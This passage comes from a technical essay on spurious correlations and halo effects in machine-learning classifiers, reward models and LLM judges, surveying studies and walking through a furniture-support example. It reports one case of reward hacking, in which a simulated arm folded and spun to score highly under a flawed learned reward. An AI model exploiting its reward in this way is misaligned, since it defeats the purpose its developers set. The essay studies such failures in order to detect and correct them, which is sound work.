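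McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training set that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the contradicting examples, the premise contains a negation that is missing from the hypothesis. A model could classify these correctly by learning a second crude rule about negation while keeping the first.

They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs for this rule and two narrower versions of it. Half of the pairs follow the rules and half break them. Four models that did well on MultiNLI were almost always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10 percent on the second. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, so a score near zero means that the model consistently applies a wrong rule.

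The failures seem to come largely from the training data. BERT, the strongest of the four models, scored 0 percent on pairs that swap subject and object, although other tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the failures were less severe.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many such cases under one name. It defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails under other conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have classified these images by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were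 smaller). It used position, and could only guess once the shapes could appear anywhere. Test images drawn like the training images could not have revealed this, because all three rules label them correctly.

### Why the easier feature tends to win

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on the simplest one and ignored the rest. But "simple" is hard to define outside such set-ups. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature.

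Suppose a linear classifier is trained on inputs that each contain a relevant feature of size *a* and a spurious one of size *b*, and both always have the same sign as the label, so either would be enough to classify the inputs. Gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the separator with the widest gap between the classes, and Alavi (2026) shows in *Peel, Don't Whack* that this separator's weights are proportional to *a* and *b*. Each feature's contribution to the decision is its weight times its size, so the contributions are in the ratio a² to b². If the spurious feature is twice as large as the relevant one, it counts four times as much, and the classifier follows it when the two disagree.

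Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple features as a trade-off. A complex rule takes longer to describe but leaves fewer errors to account for. With more data, the reduction in errors grows, so the learner may switch from a simple shortcut to a more complex and more reliable feature. More data can also lead it to learn complex cues that are unreliable. Their experiments on partly artificial data followed this pattern. So collecting more verdicts from the same judge could reduce a reward model's reliance on warmth, but it could also lead the model to rely on subtler correlates.

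Models trained by the same procedure can come to rely on different shortcuts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, the models did equally well on ordinary test data, but their results differed on tests that went beyond that data.

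In an underspecified problem, a sound model would score as well on the test set as one that relies on a spurious feature, so the test set gives no reason to choose the sound one. Two reward models with the same data and the same test accuracy could therefore reward warmth to different degrees, and the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the other. In other problems, the data itself favors the spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the image, in which case the most accurate classifier for those images had to use the ink.

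D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of *stress test* to tell such models apart, and the same kinds can be used on a judge of furniture replies. One can measure the judge's accuracy separately on friendly and curt replies, try it on another company's messages, or make a single reply warmer and see whether the score changes.

### Causal confusion in learned rewards

Reward models also rely on features that predict the preferences in the training data without causing them, a problem called *causal confusion*. In the feeding and scratching experiments by Tien and colleagues, reward models with this problem were accurate, but the robots trained with them failed at their tasks.

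In a third task, a simulated arm had to reach a target. The reward model predicted 96.6 percent of held-out preferences correctly, but the arm trained on it succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, compared with 83 percent for an arm trained on the true reward. The failing arm folded up and spun. To check whether the training algorithm was at fault, Tien and colleagues scored both arms with the learned reward. The spinning arm received 45.0 and the successful one 3.4, so the algorithm had found behaviour that scored highly under the learned reward. In the test data, the reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach.

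The reward model's inputs included the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, which played no part in the true reward. The arm did far better when Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, and it did worse the more distractors they left in. In some of their experiments, performance fell even as the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose.

An engineer can delete a spurious feature, such as a joint's speed, from a list of inputs, but this remedy is mostly unavailable for text because the same sentence often conveys both warmth and competence.

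### Training for the worst group

If the spurious feature is known, researchers can change what training rewards. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the resulting training set, Waterbirds, 95 percent of waterbirds appeared over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. Of the 4,795 images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.3 percent, but only 60.0 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average was weighted by how common each combination was in training.

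*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. On its own, it raised the worst group's accuracy to 76.9 percent on Waterbirds but left it unchanged on a set of celebrity faces. The networks were large enough to fit every training image, even in the rare groups, so no group had a high loss left to reduce. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented this perfect fit, and group DRO then reached 84.6 percent on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 21.3 percent for ordinary training with the same penalty. Adding an adjustment for small groups raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5 percent but lowered its average accuracy to 93.7 percent.

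The method needs a list of the groups, but the list need not be exact. In the face data, the task was to recognize blond hair, and the spurious feature was gender. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, the worst group's accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the exact groups and 37.8 percent with ordinary training. A rough measure of warmth, such as a count of thank-yous, might therefore give a developer some of the benefit, but only if the developer already suspects warmth.

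Li and colleagues (2023) showed that suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another, a finding Alavi reports. They called this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes UrbanCars, a set of car images in which experimenters separately control two possible shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object.

Alavi's linear model shows how training a classifier to ignore one spurious feature can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Each feature adds points if it suggests the right label and subtracts them if it suggests the wrong one, and the classifier is right if the total is positive. Suppose the car itself is worth 2 points, the background 3 and the object 2. If only the background suggests the wrong label, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the classifier is right. If a developer then trains it to ignore the object, the total drops to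 2 − 3 = −1, and it is wrong.

The background's weight has not changed, but the object had been compensating for it, so a test that used only misleading backgrounds would show greater reliance on the background. For images where both cues mislead, the total has improved from −3 to −1. In this model, suppressing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can lower accuracy on others. Alavi found the same pattern in deep networks trained on images.

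However, *MiMu* (2025) suggests that adding a weak shortcut to a strong one can make a model rely less on the strong one. A developer who stops a reward model from favouring long replies should therefore test again whether it favours warm ones, since the earlier result may no longer hold.

### Which correlations are spurious?

The researchers in these experiments decided which feature was spurious. Nobody would dispute their choice for birds and backgrounds, but the choice is less clear for language. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because the meaning depends on context. This includes correlations that most people would call legitimate clues, such as the word "amazing" predicting a positive film review, since "amazing" can be sarcastic or follow "not". By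 this argument, no word should predict the label on its own in a test of whether a machine understands language.

They also showed how easily data depart from this ideal. Suppose a word is equally likely to appear with a positive or a negative label, but the person collecting examples discards a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain it and draws again. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1/(2 − *r*). Discarding half gives 67 percent, and collecting more examples in the same way does not bring the share back to 50 percent. In SNLI they found many more words with a detectable bias than earlier work had. In models trained on SNLI, a strongly biased word on its own raised the average probability of its label by 8 to 15 percentage points, compared with words that had little bias.

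Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this standard treats very different correlations alike. If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict positive restaurant reviews. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but hardly anyone uses "amazing" to mean bad. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" also leaves a sentence's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

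Eisenstein also constructed the opposite case, in which no single word predicts the sentiment but changing any one of them reverses it. Half of the positive reviews read "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones read "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". A correlation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a word to matter, and Eisenstein concluded that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. This position is more useful for judges than the stricter standard, under which a judge of professionalism would be at fault for any link between its verdicts and a word such as "warranty".

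The test of replacing one thing and leaving the rest alone has a formal version. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the text as it would have been if an attribute such as sentiment had the value *z* and all else had stayed the same. A predictor *f* is *counterfactually invariant* to that attribute if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values *z* and *z*′, except in cases of probability zero. A judge of professionalism that met this condition for warmth would give a reply the same score however warm its author had made it.

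Nobody observes both versions of a naturally written text, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that can be tested on ordinary data, though meeting them does not prove that a predictor is invariant. The conditions depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. If a hidden common cause, such as the type of product, links sentiment to helpfulness, an invariant predictor's scores should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. When a reviewer writes to explain a star rating, the label causes the text, and the distributions should match only among reviews with the same rating.

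In an experiment on helpfulness, Veitch and colleagues arranged the training data so that only 30 percent of positive reviews counted as helpful. An ordinary model learned this link between sentiment and helpfulness, and did worse than chance on test data where 80 percent of positive reviews counted as helpful. A training penalty based on the right condition made the model more robust but somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. In another experiment, a penalty based on the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to sentiment.

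Invariance can also remove useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful as a result, but a predictor that is fully invariant to sentiment must ignore the extra detail. Likewise, a support agent who cares about the customer may think to ask whether the other table legs are sound. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide whether such a dependence is spurious in a given application. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that features that affect the label but do not determine it on their own are the more common kind in language tasks.

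### Judges without an answer key

The analogy between classifiers and judges fails when it comes to checking labels. Someone with a field guide can check whether a photograph shows a waterbird, whatever the background. For a criterion like "professional", the only labels are often the verdicts of earlier judges. If those judges relied on warmth, a new judge that does the same will look accurate on held-out examples.

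Group training has the same problem. If a developer treats competent but curt replies as a separate group, and most of them were wrongly labeled unprofessional, training for the worst group will teach the judge to repeat that mistake more reliably.

Correct labels would have to be based on what whoever wrote the criterion meant by it. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nearly everyone agrees on how to tell stars from moons, but people may disagree about what "professional" means, so whether warmth counts as a spurious feature depends on whose criterion it is.

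The furniture shop's manager could supply the missing labels for replies that are warm but not competent, or competent but not warm. Stratified tests and worst-group training would then work much as they do for bird classifiers. But they would cover only the correlates that someone thought to vary, so a judge that passed every test for warmth could still score replies higher for their length or formal vocabulary.

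## Correlations among scores: halo effects in human and machine raters

Without trustworthy labels for "professional", a researcher can still have a judge score the same replies on several criteria and check how strongly the scores correlate. If "focused", "professional" and "clear" nearly always get the same score, the three scores may all reflect a single impression. Psychologists have tested human raters this way for about a century, and recent work on language model judges uses many of their methods.

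### One impression in several ratings

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of the men under them. The officers rated qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but the ratings correlated more strongly and more evenly than Thorndike thought the real qualities could. He concluded that officers based their rating of each quality partly on a general impression of the man. This tendency became known as the halo effect.

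A judge's scores on several criteria can be correlated because the judge rates them all by warmth, which is attribute substitution, or because the judge likes the reply in general, for whatever reason. A halo therefore indicates that the scores share something, but it doesn't identify what.

Thorndike's conclusion also depended on an estimate of how strongly the qualities were really related. If healthier men also learned faster, part of the correlation between the ratings reflected a real relationship. The same doubt applies to nearly every audit of language model judges.

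### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to reduce this doubt. In their *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, researchers measure several traits, each by at least two methods that are as different as possible, and correlate every measurement with every other.

In a made-up example, a judge scores a few hundred of the furniture shop's replies for focus, professionalism and positive sentiment. Three members of staff then rate the same replies, one quality each, so that no one's impression of one quality can affect their rating of another. The first counts sentences unrelated to the customer's question, the second checks the reply against the warranty and the delivery schedule, and the third rates how positive it sounds.

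| | Judge: focus | Judge: professionalism | Judge: sentiment | Staff: focus | Staff: professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: professionalism | 0.61 | | | | |
| Judge: sentiment | 0.66 | 0.71 | | | |
| Staff: focus | **0.37** | 0.19 | 0.09 | | |
| Staff: professionalism | 0.33 | **0.51** | 0.27 | 0.40 | |
| Staff: sentiment | 0.73 | 0.79 | **0.90** | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The bold numbers are correlations between two measurements of the same quality. They should be high, which Campbell and Fiske called *convergent validity*, and higher than the correlations between different qualities, which is *discriminant validity*. Sentiment passes both tests. Focus fails the second badly, because the judge's focus score correlates at 0.73 with the staff's rating of sentiment but only 0.37 with their rating of focus. Professionalism also fails it, with corresponding correlations of 0.79 and 0.51.

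These numbers come from a simple model in which the judge weights sentiment at 0.7 and the named quality at 0.3 when scoring focus and professionalism. The rest of the matrix shows that sentiment causes most of the problem. A developer who looked only at the 0.37 and the 0.51 might miss this and conclude that the judge measures both qualities moderately well and needs less noise.

The test depends on the second method making different errors from the first, so a second language model that also relied on sentiment could not replace the staff.

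### Why correlated scores can be correct

Many audits have only the judge's own scores, which in the example would be the top three numbers of the table. To see why these cannot show a halo by themselves, suppose that each score is the sum of a true quality and a general impression that enters every score. The true qualities have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ. The impression has variance *h* and is unrelated to the qualities. The correlation between two scores is then

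(ρ + h) / (1 + h)

The scores correlate at 0.6 both when the qualities correlate at 0.6 with no general impression and when the qualities correlate at only 0.2 and *h* is 1. More scores from the same judge would not distinguish the two cases.

The choice of texts also affects the correlation between scores. Suppose half the replies come from a strong model and half from a weak one, and the strong model's average is four within-model standard deviations higher on both focus and professionalism. Even if the two qualities are unrelated within each model's replies, they correlate at 0.8 over the whole set, and a perfect judge's scores would show the same correlation. A test set with models of widely varying quality can therefore make a good judge appear to have a strong halo effect.

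### Factor collapse in benchmark judges

The best-known audits of this kind examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult questions with those of a baseline model. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the judge's prompt to also ask for verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They collected 12,000 judgments from GPT-4o and ran a *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain the correlations among the scores. A score's loading on a factor indicates how closely the two are related.

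Correctness, completeness and style loaded on the first factor, at 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81, while safety and conciseness barely did. The second factor was related mostly to correctness (0.57) and less to completeness and style (0.36 and 0.33), and the third mostly to conciseness (0.60). The three factors explained 64 percent of the variance. The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style, so the two scores were only slightly independent.

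Feuer and colleagues also compared the scores of whole models. Averaged over four judges, style correlated with the overall score at 0.999, correctness at 0.88 and conciseness at 0.11. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes noise and raises correlations, so these figures don't prove that the judges decided on style. The models also ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4, and the weakest model's answers were probably wrong, incomplete and badly written all at once.

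In a follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on the same benchmark with the same five criteria. Rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. They called this *factor collapse*, meaning that criteria with different definitions behave as if they were one. It happened even though the prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria, with the example that completeness is irrelevant to correctness. Other parts of the prompt may have encouraged some mixing, because they described short answers as typically scoring higher on both correctness and conciseness. The prompt also defined good style as conversational and friendly unless the task called for something else, so warmth was part of one criterion and could have affected scores on the others.

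This study has the same weakness as the first. The answers in the main setting again came from models as different as OPT-125M and GPT-4, and no independent ratings measured how strongly correctness and style were actually correlated. A correlation of 0.93 is high enough to doubt that real differences in quality explain all of it, but we can't tell from it how much lower the true correlation would be.

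Feuer and colleagues also checked whether a judge's overall verdict followed from its own scores for the criteria. They fitted the verdict *o* as a weighted sum of the five scores,

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

and then again with squares and products of the scores added. The share of variance in the verdict that the better fit explains is the judge's *schematic adherence*. The scores of GPT-4o-mini left 26 percent of the variance unexplained, and those of GPT-3.5-Turbo 45 percent. For DeepSeek-R1-32B the figure was 71 percent with written reasoning and between 87 and 91 percent without it.

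The highest figures probably overstate how far the judge departed from the rubric. In the settings without reasoning, the analysis could not extract a score from DeepSeek-R1-32B's output in 13 to 21 percent of cases, and it counted each of these as "no preference". The prompt also asked the judge to reconsider the weight of each criterion for every question, but the regression used fixed weights, so even a judge that followed this instruction carefully would have unexplained variance.

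A judge can have high schematic adherence even if the criteria contribute nothing to its verdict. It could first decide which answer it prefers and then give that answer the higher score on every criterion, so that its verdict follows perfectly from its scores. An audit therefore needs to measure both schematic adherence, which can reveal a verdict that depends on something outside the rubric, and discriminant validity, which can reveal scores that all depend on the same thing.

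### Ratings that follow fluency

The shared impression may be of how predictable the text is to a language model. *Perplexity* measures this without reference to the criterion. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token, and it is low when the text resembles what the model would generate.

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared perplexity with prompted judges on eight data sets in which people had rated texts on 34 criteria. The judges' prompts contained a request to rate quality in general, the name of the criterion, or a full rubric describing each score. For criteria about a text's content and presentation, such as fluency, the correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompted judges. The gap was largest for readability, at 0.73 for perplexity and 0.34 for judges with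 the full rubric.

Describing the criterion also made little difference. Across all criteria, GPT-4-Turbo's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.41 when it was asked only about quality, 0.47 when it was given the criterion's name, and 0.47 when it was given the full rubric. For Llama 3 70B, the corresponding correlations were 0.30, 0.35 and 0.37. A score for general quality therefore predicted human ratings of a criterion such as coherence almost as well as a score for that criterion did.

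This could mean that the models gave much the same general rating whatever the prompt requested, or that the human raters did. If the human raters showed a halo effect, their coherence ratings would partly reflect general quality, and a judge that rated general quality would agree with them for that reason. Agreement with human raters therefore cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and a judge trained to match such ratings would learn the halo effect.

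Perplexity did much worse where the criterion depended on facts or reasoning. For the groundedness of conversational replies, Llama 3 70B's perplexity had a correlation of 0.08 with human ratings, compared with 0.30 when the model was prompted with the rubric. On a collection of reasoning problems, the average correlation was 0.16 for perplexity and 0.39 for judges given the full rubric. The results suggest that fluency correlates unusually well with ratings of writing. They do not show that current judges compute anything like perplexity, because the strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, has no perplexity figure and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

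### An audit of essay scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) is the most careful comparison of halo in machines and people. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve language models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies worth 200 points each. After a provider withdrew access to one model, the other eleven scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had rated every essay. Each model scored each essay three times.

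Most of the registered hypotheses concerned problems other than halo. The judges differed widely in severity, with average scores ranging from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it on the 1,000-point scale. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15 to 33 percent of the score range, while the two human raters differed by about 1 percent. Yet on the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer comparing correlations would not have noticed the differences in severity. Correcting for severity did not demonstrably change which judges agreed best with people.

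A constant difference in severity does little harm when a policy trains against one judge, but it matters more if the judge changes during training. Severity shifted in all five comparisons between older and newer versions of a model, by as much as 133 points between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet. Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would leave agreement with people unchanged, but agreement changed in four of the five cases.

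Repeating the scoring made the results more stable but not more accurate. Nine judges were consistent enough by the usual standard after one scoring. But on three of the four English essay sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two human raters were from each other. Adjusting each judge's average with 100 human-scored essays cut the typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points to 160. The remaining error was disagreement about particular essays.

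For halo, Sunkavalli did not rely on raw correlations. These ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges' competency scores and from 0.54 to 0.74 for the human raters of the English essays, but good writers tend to be good at several things. The analysis instead fitted a statistical model that predicts each score:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds of a score in category *k* rather than the one below it. θ is the quality of the essay, α the severity of the judge, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for the repetition, and τ_k the threshold between the two categories. A residual is the observed score minus the predicted score. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, both residuals are positive. The measure of halo is the average correlation between residuals over all pairs of competencies.

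The registered test compared the judges' residual correlations on the Portuguese essays with those of the human raters on two sets of English essays. Sunkavalli later added a comparison, using 7,700 more calls, in which the judges scored the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters.

| Comparison | Judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Registered: different essays and traits | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
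| Added: same essays and traits, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Added: same essays and traits, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the registered comparison, the judges' mean exceeded the pooled human figure of 0.148 by 0.116, only slightly more than the required 0.10. The matched comparison gave the opposite result. No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, and on set 7 no judge showed a stronger one than even the less halo-prone rater.

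The matched comparison is better designed, but it does not settle the question. Sunkavalli added it in response to a reviewer, after seeing the first result, and acknowledged that an opposite result might not have prompted a check. The human figures also depended heavily on the method. The residual correlations for the human raters were 0.00 to 0.26 when the model was fitted to their ratings alone, but 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to their ratings and the judges' together.

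A likely reason is that the estimate of each essay's quality came from eleven judges and only two people. If a person thought an essay was better than the judges did, that person's scores on all traits would be higher than predicted. Honest disagreement would then look like halo and make the people look worse than the judges. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved, which seems right.

Another limit, which matters more for training, is that the method mostly misses errors that all judges share. Suppose every judge scored warmly written essays higher on every competency. The model would treat these essays as better and estimate a higher θ for them, so most of the shared error would disappear from the residuals. Residual halo measures impressions on which a judge differs from the other raters, so a correlate they all rely on can have a large effect on scores and barely change the measure.

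### Scoring one criterion at a time

Changing the scoring procedure gives cleaner evidence than any of these correlations, because an essay's real qualities do not depend on how the scores are requested. In another addition to the audit, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each competency. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease. About half of the measured halo therefore came from producing the five scores together.

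Some of the halo that separate calls removed may have been random. The audit sampled the judges' outputs with some randomness, so a judge scoring all five competencies in one call could by chance give an essay a high first score and keep scoring it high on the rest. This kind of halo would average out over many essays and so matter little in training. The experiment does not show how much of the removed halo was random.

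*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results and cites research on human halo effects as a reason. Separate calls stop one score from influencing the next, but a judge can still rely on the same correlate, such as warmth, in every call where the criterion is hard to assess. The 2025 audit by Feuer and colleagues fits this concern, since scoring the criteria in isolation changed the scores considerably but left the ranking of models largely the same.

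### Shared attributes, different winners

If halo were strong, two judges that preferred different replies should also disagree about the replies' separate qualities, since each would rate its favourite higher on everything. The data in *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check this. Twenty-one language models compared the replies in 50,013 pairs, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as verbosity, warmth and factual accuracy. Each model judged each attribute separately, with one call for each order of the replies, for a total of 182.7 million calls. A comparison counted only if the model chose the same reply in both orders.

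Judges often agreed on the attributes even when they disagreed on the winner. Cao and colleagues excluded two small models that mostly chose whichever reply came second. Among the remaining judges, pairs agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute comparisons when they preferred the same reply and 85.9 percent when they preferred different ones. In one case about a home workout, eight judges preferred reply A and eleven preferred reply B. All nineteen rated B more specific, and all eighteen that answered consistently rated A more insightful.

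This is evidence against a halo that covers everything. But the average hides large differences between attributes, as the figures for all 21 judges show. The last column gives the absolute value of each attribute's weight in predicting the judges' overall choices, scaled so that the average is 1.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 0.80 |
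| Warmth | 90.8% | 86.0% | 1.41 |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% | 1.56 |
| Focus | 78.0% | 66.2% | 0.76 |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 1.15 |

When judges disagree about the winner, they still agree almost perfectly about which reply is wordier, but their agreement about which is more focused falls by 12 points, to not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. A halo effect would produce this pattern, because verbosity can be judged from the length of the text, which leaves little room for an overall impression to matter, while focus requires deciding what belongs in the reply. Similarly, in Feuer and colleagues' factor analysis, conciseness remained the most separate criterion apart from safety. These differences also fit Kahneman's account, in which substitution occurs only when the target attribute is hard to assess.

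The causation could also run the other way, without a halo effect. Two judges might first disagree about which reply is more focused and therefore choose different winners. This is the more natural reading for factual accuracy, since a judge that rates a reply as inaccurate has a good reason to reject it. It is less convincing for focus, which had nearly the same weight as verbosity in predicting the winner. If disagreement about an attribute simply carried over into the verdict, the two should show more similar drops in agreement. This comparison is only suggestive, because judges agreed less about focus to begin with and the weights depend on which other attributes are in the model.

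Warmth falls between the two. Judges mostly agreed on which reply was warmer even when they preferred different ones, as one would expect of an attribute visible in every sentence. Warmth therefore plausibly influences a judge's overall impression of a reply, while that impression is unlikely to distort the judge's rating of warmth.

The finding that judges share their attribute judgments also depends on the filter for consistent answers. When Cao and colleagues used only the first answer to each question, judges agreed on attributes 76.5 percent of the time and on the winner 76.7 percent, so they no longer agreed more on attributes. Even with the filter, when two judges preferred different replies, both gave a consistent answer about focus in only 22 percent of cases. The shared judgments are therefore the clear ones, whereas a training run would also use the unclear ones.

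### Changing the weights

Cao and colleagues also tested whether a judge could be improved by keeping its attribute judgments and changing how much each one counts. They modelled the probability that a judge prefers reply A as

σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

where each *d* is 1 if the judge consistently finds more of that attribute in A, −1 if it finds more in B and 0 otherwise. Fitted to a judge's own choices, the weights *w* describe its priorities. These were stable when Cao and colleagues fitted them on different halves of the data, but they differed between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

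They fitted the weights to reference labels instead, separately for each of the 17 sources of reply pairs. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per source, reweighting did better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, although fine-tuning on all the data was better for three of them. Writing the six most important attributes into the prompt as a rubric helped three judges less than reweighting the same six did, and helped the fourth about equally.

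Reweighting can help when a judge assesses warmth and accuracy correctly but gives too much weight to warmth. It cannot correct a judgment of focus that is already influenced by sentiment, because it takes the attribute judgments as given.

A reweighted judge can also learn a correlate from the labels used to fit it. In the pairs that Cao and colleagues drew from RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the better reply was always in a plain style and the worse one in an elaborate style. Several reweighted judges matched these labels almost perfectly, which they could do by preferring the plainer reply without checking any facts. Excluding RM-Bench reduced the average gain from 5.5 to 4.0 points. Other sources had less extreme versions of the same problem. Choosing the wordier reply matched 79 percent of the labels in the Nectar data set, but only 27 percent in PPE Best-of-K. Weights fitted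 to either would include a preference about length that the criterion's writer may not share.

### Searching for correlates nobody suspected

All the audits so far started with a list of criteria or attributes. If raters rely on something not on the list, such as a habit of ending with an offer of further help, the audits will miss it. Several newer methods search preference data for such habits.

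*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis and colleagues, 2024) starts with recorded preferences and uses a language model to propose principles that would explain them, the reverse of Constitutional AI, which derives preferences from written principles. The method then merges similar proposals, tests how well each one predicts the recorded choices, and keeps the best. If the result includes "prefer the reply that thanks the user", the developer has found a possible influence on the choices that nobody had thought to check. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), by some of the same researchers, is a toolkit that measures which traits are associated with preferred replies, so that a developer can compare data sets or models.

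SEAL, short for Systematic Error Analysis for Value Alignment, applies a similar idea to reward models. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's (2024) *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Reward Modeling of Generative AI Systems*, SEAL divides features of the training data into target features, which the developer wants, and spoiler features, which the developer does not. It fits the reward model's scores as a weighted sum of these features, and each feature's weight is called its *feature imprint*. In tests with Anthropic's public preference data and reward models from the OpenAssistant project, target features left significant imprints, but the scores were also notably sensitive to spoiler features. SEAL is better suited to measuring a suspected correlate than to finding a new one, because someone has to name the features first.

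Movva and colleagues (2025), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, learn features from the data, so the features need not correspond to anything in a rubric. They train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the replies. This network describes each reply using only a few active features out of many. A language model then describes what each feature responds to, and a regression estimates how strongly the feature predicts which reply people preferred. The descriptions may be wrong, however. For example, a feature labelled "friendly tone" might partly respond to exclamation marks.

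These methods produce hypotheses about what raters reward. A regression weight can mislead even when the features are measured and named correctly. Suppose a judge scores only competence, and competence and warmth each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.6. A regression of the judge's scores on warmth alone gives warmth a weight of 0.6, although the judge ignores it.

Adding competence to the regression solves this only if competence is measured accurately. If half of the variance in that measure is noise, the regression gives measured competence a weight of 0.39 and warmth a weight of 0.37. The weight on warmth reflects the part of competence that the noisy measure missed. More data would make both estimates more precise but would not reduce their bias. Qualities such as professionalism are harder to measure than warmth, so this error will tend to overstate how much warmth matters to a judge.

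A low correlation can also hide a judge's reliance on warmth. If warmth hardly varies among the replies, the scores of a judge that relies on it heavily will show little correlation with it, and the reliance may become visible only after training has produced much warmer replies. To test whether a judge responds to warmth itself, someone has to make a reply warmer, keep the rest the same and see whether the score changes.

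## Edited texts: changing one attribute and watching the score

A *counterfactual edit* is a rewrite that aims to change one attribute of a text and leave the rest alone. One edit to the competent furniture reply could add thanks and sympathy while keeping every fact. Another could replace the delivery date with "soon" and drop the contact person while keeping the tone. If a judge applies "professional" as the shop's manager meant it, the score should stay the same after the first edit and fall after the second.

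A test needs both edits. Suppose the original reply deserves 8 for competence and 5 for warmth, the first edit raises warmth to 9, and the second lowers competence to 4.

| What the judge scores as "professional" | Original | Warmer, same facts | Vaguer, same tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence only | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Warmth only | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 30% competence, 70% warmth | 5.9 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
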